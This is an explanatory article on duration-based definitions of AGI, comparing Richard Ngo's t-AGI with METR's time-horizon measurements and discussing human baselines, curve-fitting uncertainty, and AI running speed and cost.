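# Human time, AI running time and cost in duration-based definitions of AGI

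## What is a duration-based definition of AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Researchers have not agreed on a test for it, and they often speak of it as a threshold that a system either has or has not crossed. A duration-based definition instead places systems on a scale, according to how long a person would need to do the tasks they can handle. A system can be very good at tasks that take a person a minute and still be poor at tasks that take a month.

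The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed the best-known definition of this kind in 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later turned a related idea into a measurement.

### Ngo's t-AGI

Ngo calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when each expert has time *t* for the task. For example, a 1-minute AGI has to do better on most of these tasks than most experts can do in a minute. *t* can be any duration, and Ngo's examples run from a second to a year.

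| *t* | A task at which the system would have to beat most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Telling whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short passage of text |
| 1 hour | Diagnosing a patient |
| 1 day | Reviewing a scientific paper |
| 1 month | Writing a large piece of software, such as a new operating system |
| 1 year | Nearly anything, since even a project like the proof of Fermat's last theorem mostly breaks down into shorter parts |

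Ngo suggests that a task's length matters so much because staying coherent over a long stretch of work is hard, even for people. As a task runs longer, a language model also drifts further from the situations in its training. Training on long tasks also takes more computation and more calendar time, so developers can gather less data from it. Ngo offered these reasons as intuitions and treated the framework's value as an empirical question. In 2023 he judged that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs.

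The definition compares AIs with experts because laypeople have so little practice at most tasks. Most people hardly play chess or program, for example, so beating them at either means little. Ngo doubted that the exact threshold for counting as an expert would matter much. He also sketched an extension, the (*t*,*n*)-AGI, which has to beat any group of *n* people working together for time *t*.

### METR's time horizon

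Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, credit Ngo with the idea of using human time to put AI capabilities in context, and set out a way to measure capabilities in those terms. Their main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that an AI is predicted to complete half the time.

The procedure begins by measuring how long tasks take people. The 2025 suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person between one and 30 seconds. One of these, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes about three seconds. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster by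 writing code for graphics chips.

METR hired skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them doing the tasks. It calls them baseliners. The human time of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. If one baseliner succeeds in 30 minutes and another in two hours, the human time is one hour, whereas an ordinary average would be 75 minutes. Kwa and colleagues had no human timings for 21 tasks and used researchers' estimates instead.

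Then the AI systems attempt the same tasks. A language model on its own only reads and writes text, in chunks called tokens (a token is roughly a short word or a piece of a longer one). To do several hours' worth of programming, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, then repeatedly carries out the actions it chooses and returns the results. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. The computation an agent uses while working is called inference compute, to distinguish it from the computation used to train the model. The number of tokens is a rough measure of inference compute, and developers usually charge by the token.

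Each agent needs to be run more than once on each task, because it may pass on one run and fail on the next. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the organisation posts its results, describes six independent runs per task, each up to a limit on tokens and time. Every run counts as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, the pass mark is generally the target the baseliners were trying to reach.

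Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and the last step is to fit a curve to that decline. For each agent Kwa and colleagues fit

$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where *t* is the human time of the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% point by construction. Because the formula uses logarithms, only ratios of time matter. Going from one hour to two cuts the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

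Suppose an agent passes 80% of its runs on one-hour tasks and 20% of its runs on sixteen-hour tasks. The curve through those two points has *h* = 4 hours and, with natural logarithms, β = 1. The formula then reduces to *h*/(*h* + *t*), which gives 4/5 at one hour, 4/8 at four hours and 4/20 at sixteen. The agent's 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real agents, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

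A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks whose length is close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it passed about a third of them on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Where measured horizons stand

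The oldest model that Kwa and colleagues tested, GPT-2 from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from early 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Over that period, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months.

It now grows faster than that. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the update's two headline figures, citing the news site The Information: the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours after two more doublings, or about seven months, around the middle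 of 2027. Kwa and colleagues extended their own trend in 2025 and put the same milestone between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

The level is much less certain than the growth. METR had been running out of long tasks. In its January 2026 release of an enlarged suite, METR (2026) noted that it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. By May, METR was warning on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update adds much longer tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported, along with open-ended ones on which models do worse. But according to Faisal, most human times in the new suite are estimates too. The figure of "a working week" is therefore based largely on judgements of how long the work would take someone, and only in small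 part on measured times.

Estimated horizons also depend on the choice of curve. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that reasonable alternatives to the logistic fit lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The choice of tasks adds further uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how uncertainty in the human times affects the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. Horizons were more sensitive, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual variation between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The analysis did not test the possibility that METR had stronger baseliners on its harder tasks, which could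 also change the doubling time.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty mostly does rise that way, but the line is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that take people a few minutes. An AI can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains, so a steady doubling time need not mean steady progress in whatever makes long tasks hard.

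### How the two ideas differ

Ngo and METR compare different things, so a one-hour horizon does not by itself show that a system is a 1-hour AGI.

Writing a short article is one of Ngo's one-hour tasks. Under his definition, the experts each get an hour, the AI gets the same assignment, and its article has to be better than most of theirs. The one-hour limit applies to the experts, and the articles are compared on quality. METR would need a version of the task with a pass mark that a program could check. Human baseliners would work until they reached that mark, and if they typically took an hour, it would be a one-hour task. The AI would pass by reaching the same mark, with no extra credit for exceeding it.

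An agent that always barely passes can thus have a long horizon and still produce worse work than most experts. Conversely, a system can produce better work than an expert could in the time but fail the automatic check because it breaks one strict requirement.

The two approaches overlap in seven of the 170 tasks in METR's 2025 study. These tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems with graded scores, and METR rates each at eight hours. To pass, an agent has to match the average score of people who worked on the problem for seven to nine hours. This is close to Ngo's comparison, except that the agent is compared with the average person instead of most experts.

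Human failures also complicate the comparison. Outside the very short tasks, about half of the human attempts that Kwa and colleagues used were successful (286 of 558). METR takes the human time from the successes alone, so an agent that passes half of its one-hour tasks may be no less reliable than the people who set the times. ErnestScribbler found that taking the failed human attempts into account raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Ngo's definition avoids this problem because an expert who fails within the time still sets a result for the AI to beat, though a poor one. But it requires much more breadth, since "most cognitive tasks" covers far more than software.

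### The unit and the allowance

Both Ngo and METR measure the length of a task in human time. How much the AI may use to do the task, its allowance, is a separate matter. METR warns against the common mistake of reading a time horizon as the length of time an agent can work on its own. An agent with a two-hour horizon might need ten minutes or a whole day for a task that takes a human two hours.

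Anyone who wants to apply a duration-based definition has several allowances to choose from:

- **Running time**, by the clock. A 1-hour AGI might have to finish within the hour, or it might be free to take a week.
- **Attempts.** The system may get a single try, or many tries of which only the best counts.
- **Tokens**, with a cap on how much the model may read and write in one attempt.
- **Money**, either as a fixed sum or in proportion to what a person would charge for the same work.
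- **A share of the available compute**, up to and including all the computing capacity in the world.

These limits can change separately. Running ten copies of an agent in parallel for an hour uses ten times as many tokens as running one and costs ten times as much, but the elapsed time is still one hour. When token prices fall, the same amount of money buys more tokens.

Ngo deliberately left the allowance open in his definition. He set aside the question of test-time compute (another name for inference compute), meaning how many copies of the AI run and for how long. He suggested that a principled measure would probably be the fraction of the world's compute that a task needs. But he expected the usual bottleneck to be whether an AI can do a task at all, and he thought that once it can, it will almost always need only a negligible fraction of the world's compute.

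Ngo's claim is a prediction, and it sets a generous standard. A run that cost a hundred times an expert's fee would still use a negligible proportion of the world's compute, so Ngo could be right about the bottleneck even if the AI cost far more than the expert. He also assumes that whether a system "can do the task at all" doesn't depend on how much it may spend. If an agent fails with a small budget and succeeds with a large one, whether it can do the task is undefined until someone specifies the budget.

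Every run has to stop somewhere, so METR caps both tokens and time. It fits its curve to the success rate over all the runs rather than the best one, and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. The published horizon, measured in hours of human time, applies to a particular agent working within those limits, and the same model may have a different horizon with a different token budget.

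## Why is the task timed by a human and not by the AI?

An AI agent's running time varies greatly with the company that serves the model and with how the agent is set up, so METR does not publish running times for the agents it tests. Running times would be easier to collect than human times, since a computer logs them anyway, whereas Kwa and colleagues needed more than 2,500 hours of human attempts to find out how long their tasks take people.

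Suppose two agents fix the same fault in a program, one in five minutes and the other in fifty. The slower one may run on older chips or a busy server, or it may have tried several repairs that didn't work. If a longer running time earned a higher score, the slower agent would score ten times higher for the same repair. Rewarding shorter running times instead would rank a quick agent that can only do trivial jobs above a slow one that can write an operating system. Human time avoids both problems because it is a property of the task. It stays the same when a data centre installs new chips or a developer cuts its prices, so an evaluator can compare a model from 2019 with one from 2026 on the same task.

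Ngo also times the human. In reply to a reader, he said the whole point of his framework was to compare what AIs can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time.

### One scale for unlike tasks

Models score close to zero when an AI benchmark appears and close to the maximum a few years later, after which the benchmark no longer separates good models from better ones. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* notes that forecasters cannot predict scores on tests hard enough to challenge future AIs, because nobody has written those tests yet. In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), the METR researcher explains that people who wanted to track progress over many years had to compare benchmarks by intuition. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts a three-second question about file names and eight hours of machine learning research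 on the same scale.

Other measures of difficulty could do this too. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, listed a rating out of ten, the years of education a task requires, the share of people who succeed at it, and, for games, a rating based on wins and losses. Rein expects ratings and success rates mostly to reflect how much expertise a task requires, which ordinary benchmarks already cover. By that standard, AI looked very capable in 2025 because it could solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that very few people can. Yet it still often failed at errands slightly harder than booking a flight, and METR wanted a scale that would reflect those failures as well as the successes.

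METR tries to take expertise out of the measurement by timing people who already have it. In Rein's view, the measured time then reflects something like the number of actions a task requires, which may be closer to the ability to act as an agent. He called this speculative and said that METR had certainly not tried every alternative.

Filan pointed out that timing tasks by a human can, oddly, give two tasks the same length even though far fewer people can do one of them. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and solving a simple differential equation takes about as long for someone who has learned how. Filan also offered the defence that the extra difficulty is background knowledge, which a system can learn.

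Whether human time is a good scale for AI is partly an empirical question, and on METR's software tasks it predicts the models' success fairly well. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate across tasks (R² ≈ 0.8).

Human time is a rougher guide to whether a particular AI can do a particular task. The statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian checked how often an AI gets the same result on every run of a task. If human time determined the chance of success and the runs were independent, the results would all match in about 60% of these sets of runs. In METR's data, they match in 83%. Much of an AI's success or failure on a task must therefore depend on something other than the task's length. Kwa and colleagues identified one such factor, which they call messiness. Models do worse on messier tasks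 of the same length, such as those where the environment changes while they work. Expertise also still matters. One of METR's long tasks is to break a modified version of an old cryptographic function, and Rein concedes that it depends more on knowing the right attack than on carrying out many steps.

Human time is a weaker predictor of AI success outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to repeat its analysis on video-understanding tasks, where human time correlated only weakly with AI success. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant work. The evidence for the scale therefore comes mainly from the kind of task METR built it for.

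### What a four-hour horizon means

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at about 4 hours 49 minutes. In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the original study, wrote a list of corrections for METR. The first was that the horizon measures how much serial human labour the AI can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long the AI can work alone. He added that AIs are usually much faster than people at the tasks they solve.

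An agent that runs unattended all night may have a horizon of only 20 minutes, if a person would finish the same work in 20 minutes.

METR also requires a long task to be serial, meaning that nobody could easily split it into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

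"Labour replaced" also does not mean that an employer can hand over every task shorter than the horizon. Half the attempts at that length fail, and METR pointed out in its January note that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Kwa also warned that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if a person has to step in half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complex and each will take longer to fix. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, written when the best horizons were around an hour, gives reliability as one reason why many much shorter real-world tasks had not been automated.

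The type of work matters even more. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. He estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. Models also lag at work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reported that in METR's November 2026 update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

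The meaning of a time horizon becomes unclear when the horizon is very long. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI can stand in for a person on a three-year project, with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project with no feedback. METR's tasks involve no interaction with a person, so its data cannot settle the question.

### Whose time counts?

The time a task takes depends on who does it. Rein thinks METR would have gotten useless numbers by timing people picked at random, since those people don't do such tasks in real life. Even among people who do, times vary widely. In one of his examples, an experienced data scientist needs a few minutes to write a script of 20 or 30 lines that processes a small data file, while a junior colleague needs perhaps 15 to 30 minutes.

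Familiarity with the project can matter more than skill. METR's baseliners know their field but are new to each task. To see what difference this makes, Kwa and colleagues had both contractors and the code's regular maintainers fix a small set of real issues in METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer.

Because of that gap, an AI with a horizon of one hour in contractor time has a horizon of 3 to 12 minutes in maintainer time. Kwa and colleagues found that AI agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would. This makes sense, since an agent also sees the code for the first time. METR therefore advises people to think of its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and accepts that its human times are probably too long for professionals doing similar work in their own jobs. The newcomer's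 time is better for predicting what an AI can do, but a firm wondering whether an agent can take over from a veteran needs the veteran's time.

The choice of person can affect the measured rate of progress. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software issues. Its time labels are estimates of how long an engineer would need after spending a few hours getting to know the code. Horizons there doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the labels may explain the difference, because they found that the labels underestimate contractors' times most on the easiest issues. Weaker models can do only those issues, so their horizons come out too short and later progress looks faster than it was.

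Skill has the same effect as familiarity. Kwa notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's baseliners. Had METR hired them, its measured task times would be shorter, and so would every AI's horizon, even though no AI would perform any worse. Under Ngo's definition, better experts affect the comparison more directly, because they produce better work in the same time *t* and the AI has to beat that work.

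### Expertise that took years to build

The time an expert takes to do a task doesn't include the years spent learning how. One reader of Ngo's proposal objected that the physicist Edward Witten could use intuitions built up over many years to answer, in one second, many string theory questions that were far beyond the AI of 2023. A chess grandmaster's instant choice of move raises the same problem.

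The reader also gave an example from his work on a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After a month or two of puzzling over the design, he could list the consequences of a weaker laser as soon as someone suggested it, which nobody could have done without that earlier work. He proposed that the expert in a *t*-AGI comparison should start out knowing only things that appear several times on the internet. He also liked the idea of asking how many months it would take to train a bright graduate to do the task, instead of timing the task itself.

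Ngo was not persuaded by either. He replied that most human knowledge is on the internet, so someone would have to cherry-pick questions to make the problem serious. He counted a month of new lidar research as a one-month task, which his framework predicts needs a 1-month AGI, but he considered it unfair to quiz an AI about a device that only the expert has studied. He also thought training time would be a poor replacement for the time a human spends on the task, because a graduate could do many things with no training that AI could not.

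This reply preserves the framework, but it relies on a rule that isn't in the definition. The lidar question is a one-second task if the clock starts when someone asks it, and a one-month task if it starts when the expert first encounters the device. Ngo has to decide case by case which starting point is fair. METR always starts the clock when the baseliner arrives with general professional knowledge but no knowledge of the project. That rule would exclude the lidar designer's quick answer but not Witten's, since a qualified baseliner for his task would already know string theory.

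Another reader reversed the objection and asked about learning. Becoming a surgeon, or learning higher mathematics from scratch, takes people much longer than a year. An AI might be able to do every existing job and still be unable to learn a new one. Ngo's suggestion that a 1-year AGI could do nearly anything assumes that longer projects break down into shorter parts, and it is not obvious that learning a profession does.

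### Averages and failed attempts

METR combines the baseliners' times into one number by taking their geometric mean. According to Kwa's January note for METR, ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

METR leaves out failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes people. Suppose four people try a task, two finish in three hours, and two give up after six. METR records three hours, although half the group would have needed more than six, if they could have finished at all. Medical statisticians face the same problem when patients leave a trial before it ends. Their standard method, survival analysis, treats the time in each incomplete record as a minimum. Kwa agrees that using it would increase the measured task times.

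METR leaves out failed attempts because a failure often reveals little about the task, whereas a success shows that someone can do it in that time. In the AXRP interview, Rein describes people who failed because METR had misjudged their expertise, the test equipment broke, or they got bored. METR's bonuses for success could also lead a struggling baseliner to quit early and move on to an easier task.

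METR's method also treats each human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler, whose reanalysis produced longer horizons by counting the failed attempts, included the uncertainty from those failures, from the small number of people per task, and from the tasks that no one completed, for which METR had used other estimates. This widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by only 14%. A systematic error in the human times matters far more. If it were as large as the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, the true value of a published five-hour horizon could be anywhere from about two hours to eleven and a half.

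Doubling times hardly moved, and the reason is simple arithmetic. If every human time is too long by the same factor *c*, every horizon is too long by that factor as well. The trend line runs through the logarithms of the horizons, and

$$\log(c \cdot h) = \log c + \log h,$$

so the error lifts the whole line without tilting it.

An error that grows with task length changes the slope of the trend line. This would happen if METR had assigned its strongest baseliners to its hardest tasks, but the effect on the long-run trend would be modest. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or roughly 13 doublings. If the people on the longest tasks were twice as fast as those on the shortest, METR would measure 12 doublings instead of 13, and its estimated doubling time would be about 8% too long.

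The same mistake matters much more over a shorter stretch. Real growth from two hours to eight is two doublings, and an error of a factor of two within that range would hide one of them. Kwa's note passes on a related warning from his METR colleague Tom Cunningham that if METR's estimates of human time for the longer tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

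Failed human attempts can also help set the standard the AI has to meet. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the length of the longest tasks on which an AI is still more reliable than the human baseliners. By that definition, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

However, the results are extremely sensitive to how well the baseliners perform. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gives a headline figure of more than 800,000 years, but the same analysis puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 35.9 minutes if people with better incentives would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. Both human and AI success rates decline as tasks get longer, and when the two curves run close together, a small shift in one can move the crossing point enormously. In the same analysis, the estimate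 of when AI reaches human level moved much less, from early to late 2026. METR's fixed 50% threshold is more arbitrary than a comparison with people but far more stable.

### Is ten times the horizon ten times the ability?

People often describe progress in multiples, for example by saying that one model has ten times the horizon of another. This is a well-defined comparison of task lengths, but it does not show that the model with the longer horizon is ten times as capable, or that every tenfold increase is an equally large step.

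The recalculation of METR's horizons by Nguyen and Fithian shows why. Where METR's curve assumes a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, they let the data determine the shape, with a model that in its simpler form is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\, f(\log_2 t).$$

Here *p* is the AI's chance of success, α is its ability, β sets how strongly success depends on difficulty, and *f* converts human time into difficulty. All 26 AIs share the same *f*, which can be curved but never decreases as human time increases. As a test, the model was fitted to some groups of tasks and used to predict the results on the others. It beat the straight-line version on all 12 scores used.

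The fitted *f* is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. An AI's 50% horizon is the task length at which its ability matches the difficulty, that is, where *f* equals α/β. Where *f* is nearly flat, a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. For example, suppose that difficulty rises by one unit with each doubling of human time on most of the scale, but by only 0.2 units in the flat region. A tenfold increase in human time is about 3.3 doublings, so going from 30 minutes to five hours would take 3.3 units of extra ability, while going from 3 minutes to 30 would take less than 0.7.

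The correction matters most for models from around the time of GPT-4, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon are similarly likely to succeed at tasks of every length. For the strongest AIs in the data, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

They also plotted the abilities (α) without converting them into time. After rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's graph, with an R² of 0.996. METR's steady upward line may therefore be a better picture of growing ability than of growing horizons in the strict sense. This depends on *f* being close to linear over most of the range. METR's data end at tasks of about 30 hours, and *f* could flatten or steepen beyond that. If it flattens, horizons will rise sharply with little change in ability.

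Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same amount of extra heat. Lewis thinks benchmark data can rank models, but doubts that they can show how much better one model is than another or whether progress is speeding up. Human time does have equal units, but they are units of human work. In the flat region that Nguyen and Fithian measured, equal steps in human work are unequal steps for AI.

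Forecasts have the same problem. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's data. All four fit about equally well and give similar values for the past, but their predictions differ sharply.

### Tasks with no common unit

The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025) questions whether a single scale of difficulty can exist. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it would be strange to conclude that Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand, factoring an enormous number and persuading a head of state to end a war are difficult for reasons that have little in common, so the author sees no reason to expect hours to measure the difficulty of all of them.

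The essay also proposes that a good measure of agency should help explain how people differ from one another, since people are the only capable agents we know well. Time horizon does poorly on this test, because nobody would say a long time horizon was what made Isaac Newton or James Watt unusual.

One commenter rejected that test because AI minds have different limits from human ones. Working memory explains much of the variation in human intelligence, but it might explain almost none among aliens who all had vast working memories. Similarly, task length could be a good guide to differences between AIs even if it is a poor guide to differences between people. The author agreed that AIs may need different measures but said that nobody yet knows which ones.

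Another commenter argued that METR's time-horizon trend could be useful without a theory to explain it. Researchers already rely on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, without being able to derive them from first principles. This is a good defence of the trend for software tasks, which METR has data on. It is a weaker defence of predictions about scientific discovery or political persuasion, which are the essay's main concern and which METR's task suite does not cover.

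In 2023, a reader raised a similar objection to Ngo. The reader compared two tasks that would each take a person a month. He thought AI might soon summarise a 10,000-page book, but that language models would never invent a new kind of lidar. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but claimed it would master them closer together than people would otherwise expect. He also doubted that the summary was the easy task, because under his definition the AI would have to write a better one than an expert could after a whole month with the book.

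## How much faster than people do AI systems work, and when does that count?

When an AI agent completes a task, it is usually several times faster than a person would be. METR attributes this mostly to the agent taking fewer actions. A programmer tends to write some code, run it, correct it and look things up, whereas an agent can often write a working program in one go and has less to look up. Many agents also write code much faster than people. METR does not publish running times, so more exact figures must come from other benchmarks.

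### Running times on tasks of known length

Few published results give both a human time and an AI running time for the same work. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step research tasks, gives both. Experts with PhDs took 39 hours to work through the whole set, and AI models took between 7 and 26 hours. The models were 1.5 to 5 times faster, but they succeeded far less often, and the comparison includes time spent on failed attempts.

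The gap can be much wider in software. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, agents rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 working hours a week, that makes the agent 6 to 49 times faster. In calendar time it was 24 to 204 times faster, because the engineer's weeks include nights and weekends off. Both ranges are wide because the human time is a guess. The rebuilt toolkit also failed one of 2,001 tests, and Epoch AI cannot rule out that the model had memorized parts of the original during training.

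Some agent runs take hours or even days. An agent worked for 19 days on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) had agents redo the analysis of published biology studies from the raw data, and the average attempt took 6.8 hours.

METR's comparison covers only the tasks that agents complete, which makes the agents look faster than they would to someone waiting for a finished job. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 long computer tasks. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved a task, it typically took 24 minutes. But most runs in the study failed, about 800 of them after using the full three hours.

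Failed runs can cancel much of an AI system's speed advantage. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time at a task that takes a person eight hours, and that it takes one hour when it succeeds and three when it fails. Counting only successful runs, it is eight times as fast as the person. If someone reruns it after each failure, it will fail once on average before it succeeds, so the task takes four hours on average. The agent is then only twice as fast as the person, even if checking the result takes no time.

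### Steps, tokens and fast modes

An agent's running time depends on how many steps it takes and how long each step lasts, and models differ greatly in both. Li and colleagues found that Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 needed a median of 58 steps to solve a task, at 141 seconds per step, while MiniMax M3 needed 218 steps, at 23 seconds each. Multiplying steps by seconds per step gives about 136 minutes for hy4 and 84 minutes for M3, so M3 would probably finish first despite taking almost four times as many steps.

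Generating output takes up part of the time per step, and developers now charge extra for faster output. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs Claude Opus 5.5 at up to 2.5 times its usual output speed without changing what it can do. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers a similar speed-up for GPT-5.6 Sol and guarantees more than 80 tokens per second. It costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, twice the standard prices listed by Artificial Analysis (2026). In February 2026, the first fast version of Claude cost up to six times the standard rate for the same 2.5-fold speed-up, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*.

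An AI system that generates 80 tokens per second writes well over 3,000 words a minute, while a fast typist manages about 100. Agents finish tasks less than 30 times as fast as people, because much of what they write is reasoning that never appears in the final product, and because they must wait for the programs they run.

### Equal horizons, different delivery times

Fast modes show that speed and capability are separate advantages. Without a time limit, a model should pass the same tasks and get the same time horizon in fast mode as at normal speed, but it finishes the work sooner.

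The difference between two models can be much larger. Suppose that agents A and B both have a horizon of eight hours, but A does an eight-hour task in half an hour and B takes five hours. A scale based on human time ranks them equal, and the difference in speed doesn't matter to someone who assigns a job in the evening and reads the result the next morning. But if a project has twenty such stages, and each needs the result of the one before, A finishes in 10 hours and B in 100, or more than four days, leaving failures aside. Running extra copies of B would not help, because no copy can begin a stage until the previous one is done.

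The fastest models are often not the most capable. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranks capability and time per task separately. Claude Fable 5.2 comes first in capability, while GPT-6 Luna, set to low effort, is the quickest at 0.6 minutes per task. METR's trend line follows only the best-performing model at each point in time. As David Rein noted in the AXRP interview, it leaves out weaker models that run faster, so it does not show how quickly AI could complete work of a given difficulty.

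Some definitions include speed. The "superhuman coder" in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, for instance, must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

### What speed cannot shorten

A faster model does not make a laboratory experiment, a training run or a compiler go faster, and it does not make a colleague answer email sooner. Suppose a task takes a person *H* hours, of which *w* are spent waiting for things like these. An AI that does everything else *s* times faster needs

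$$T = w + \frac{H-w}{s}$$

hours, and its overall speed-up is *H*/*T*. However large *s* becomes, *T* never drops below *w*, so the speed-up can never exceed *H*/*w*. Computer engineers know the same relationship as Amdahl's law.

If a ten-hour task includes two hours of waiting, an AI that does the rest ten times faster than a person needs 2 + 8/10 = 2.8 hours. Its overall speed-up is about 3.6, and no AI could exceed 5 because the waiting still takes two hours.

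| Speed on the part that isn't waiting | Total time | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 10 hours | 1 |
| 2.5 times faster | 5.2 hours | 1.9 |
| 10 times faster | 2.8 hours | 3.6 |
| 100 times faster | 2.08 hours | 4.8 |
| No limit | 2 hours | 5 |

Going from ten times faster to a hundred times faster saves only 43 minutes.

The same formula gives the speedup from a fast mode. Li and colleagues found that agents spend between 48% and 76% of a run waiting for the model, depending on the model, and the rest on programs and tools. Making the model 2.5 times faster would therefore make a run only 1.4 to 1.8 times faster, and an infinitely fast model would make it 1.9 to 4.2 times faster. The actual gain from a fast mode is probably smaller than the formula predicts, because Anthropic says that it mainly speeds up the writing of tokens rather than shortening the delay before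 the first one.

Experiments are the clearest case of work that thinking cannot replace. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), an agent has to write training tasks of the right difficulty for another AI model. It can only find out how difficult a draft is by running the other model on it, so even an agent that wrote drafts instantly would have to wait for these trial runs before adjusting its tasks. The agent Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with three hours, and the improvement came mainly from getting the difficulty right.

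Waiting for people can take up even more of a project. A job might involve eight hours of work and three questions for a manager, who takes four hours to answer each one. A person would finish in 20 hours, and an agent that does its own part ten times faster would still need 12.8 hours. METR's tasks involve no other people, so an agent's speed on them probably overstates its speed in an ordinary office job.

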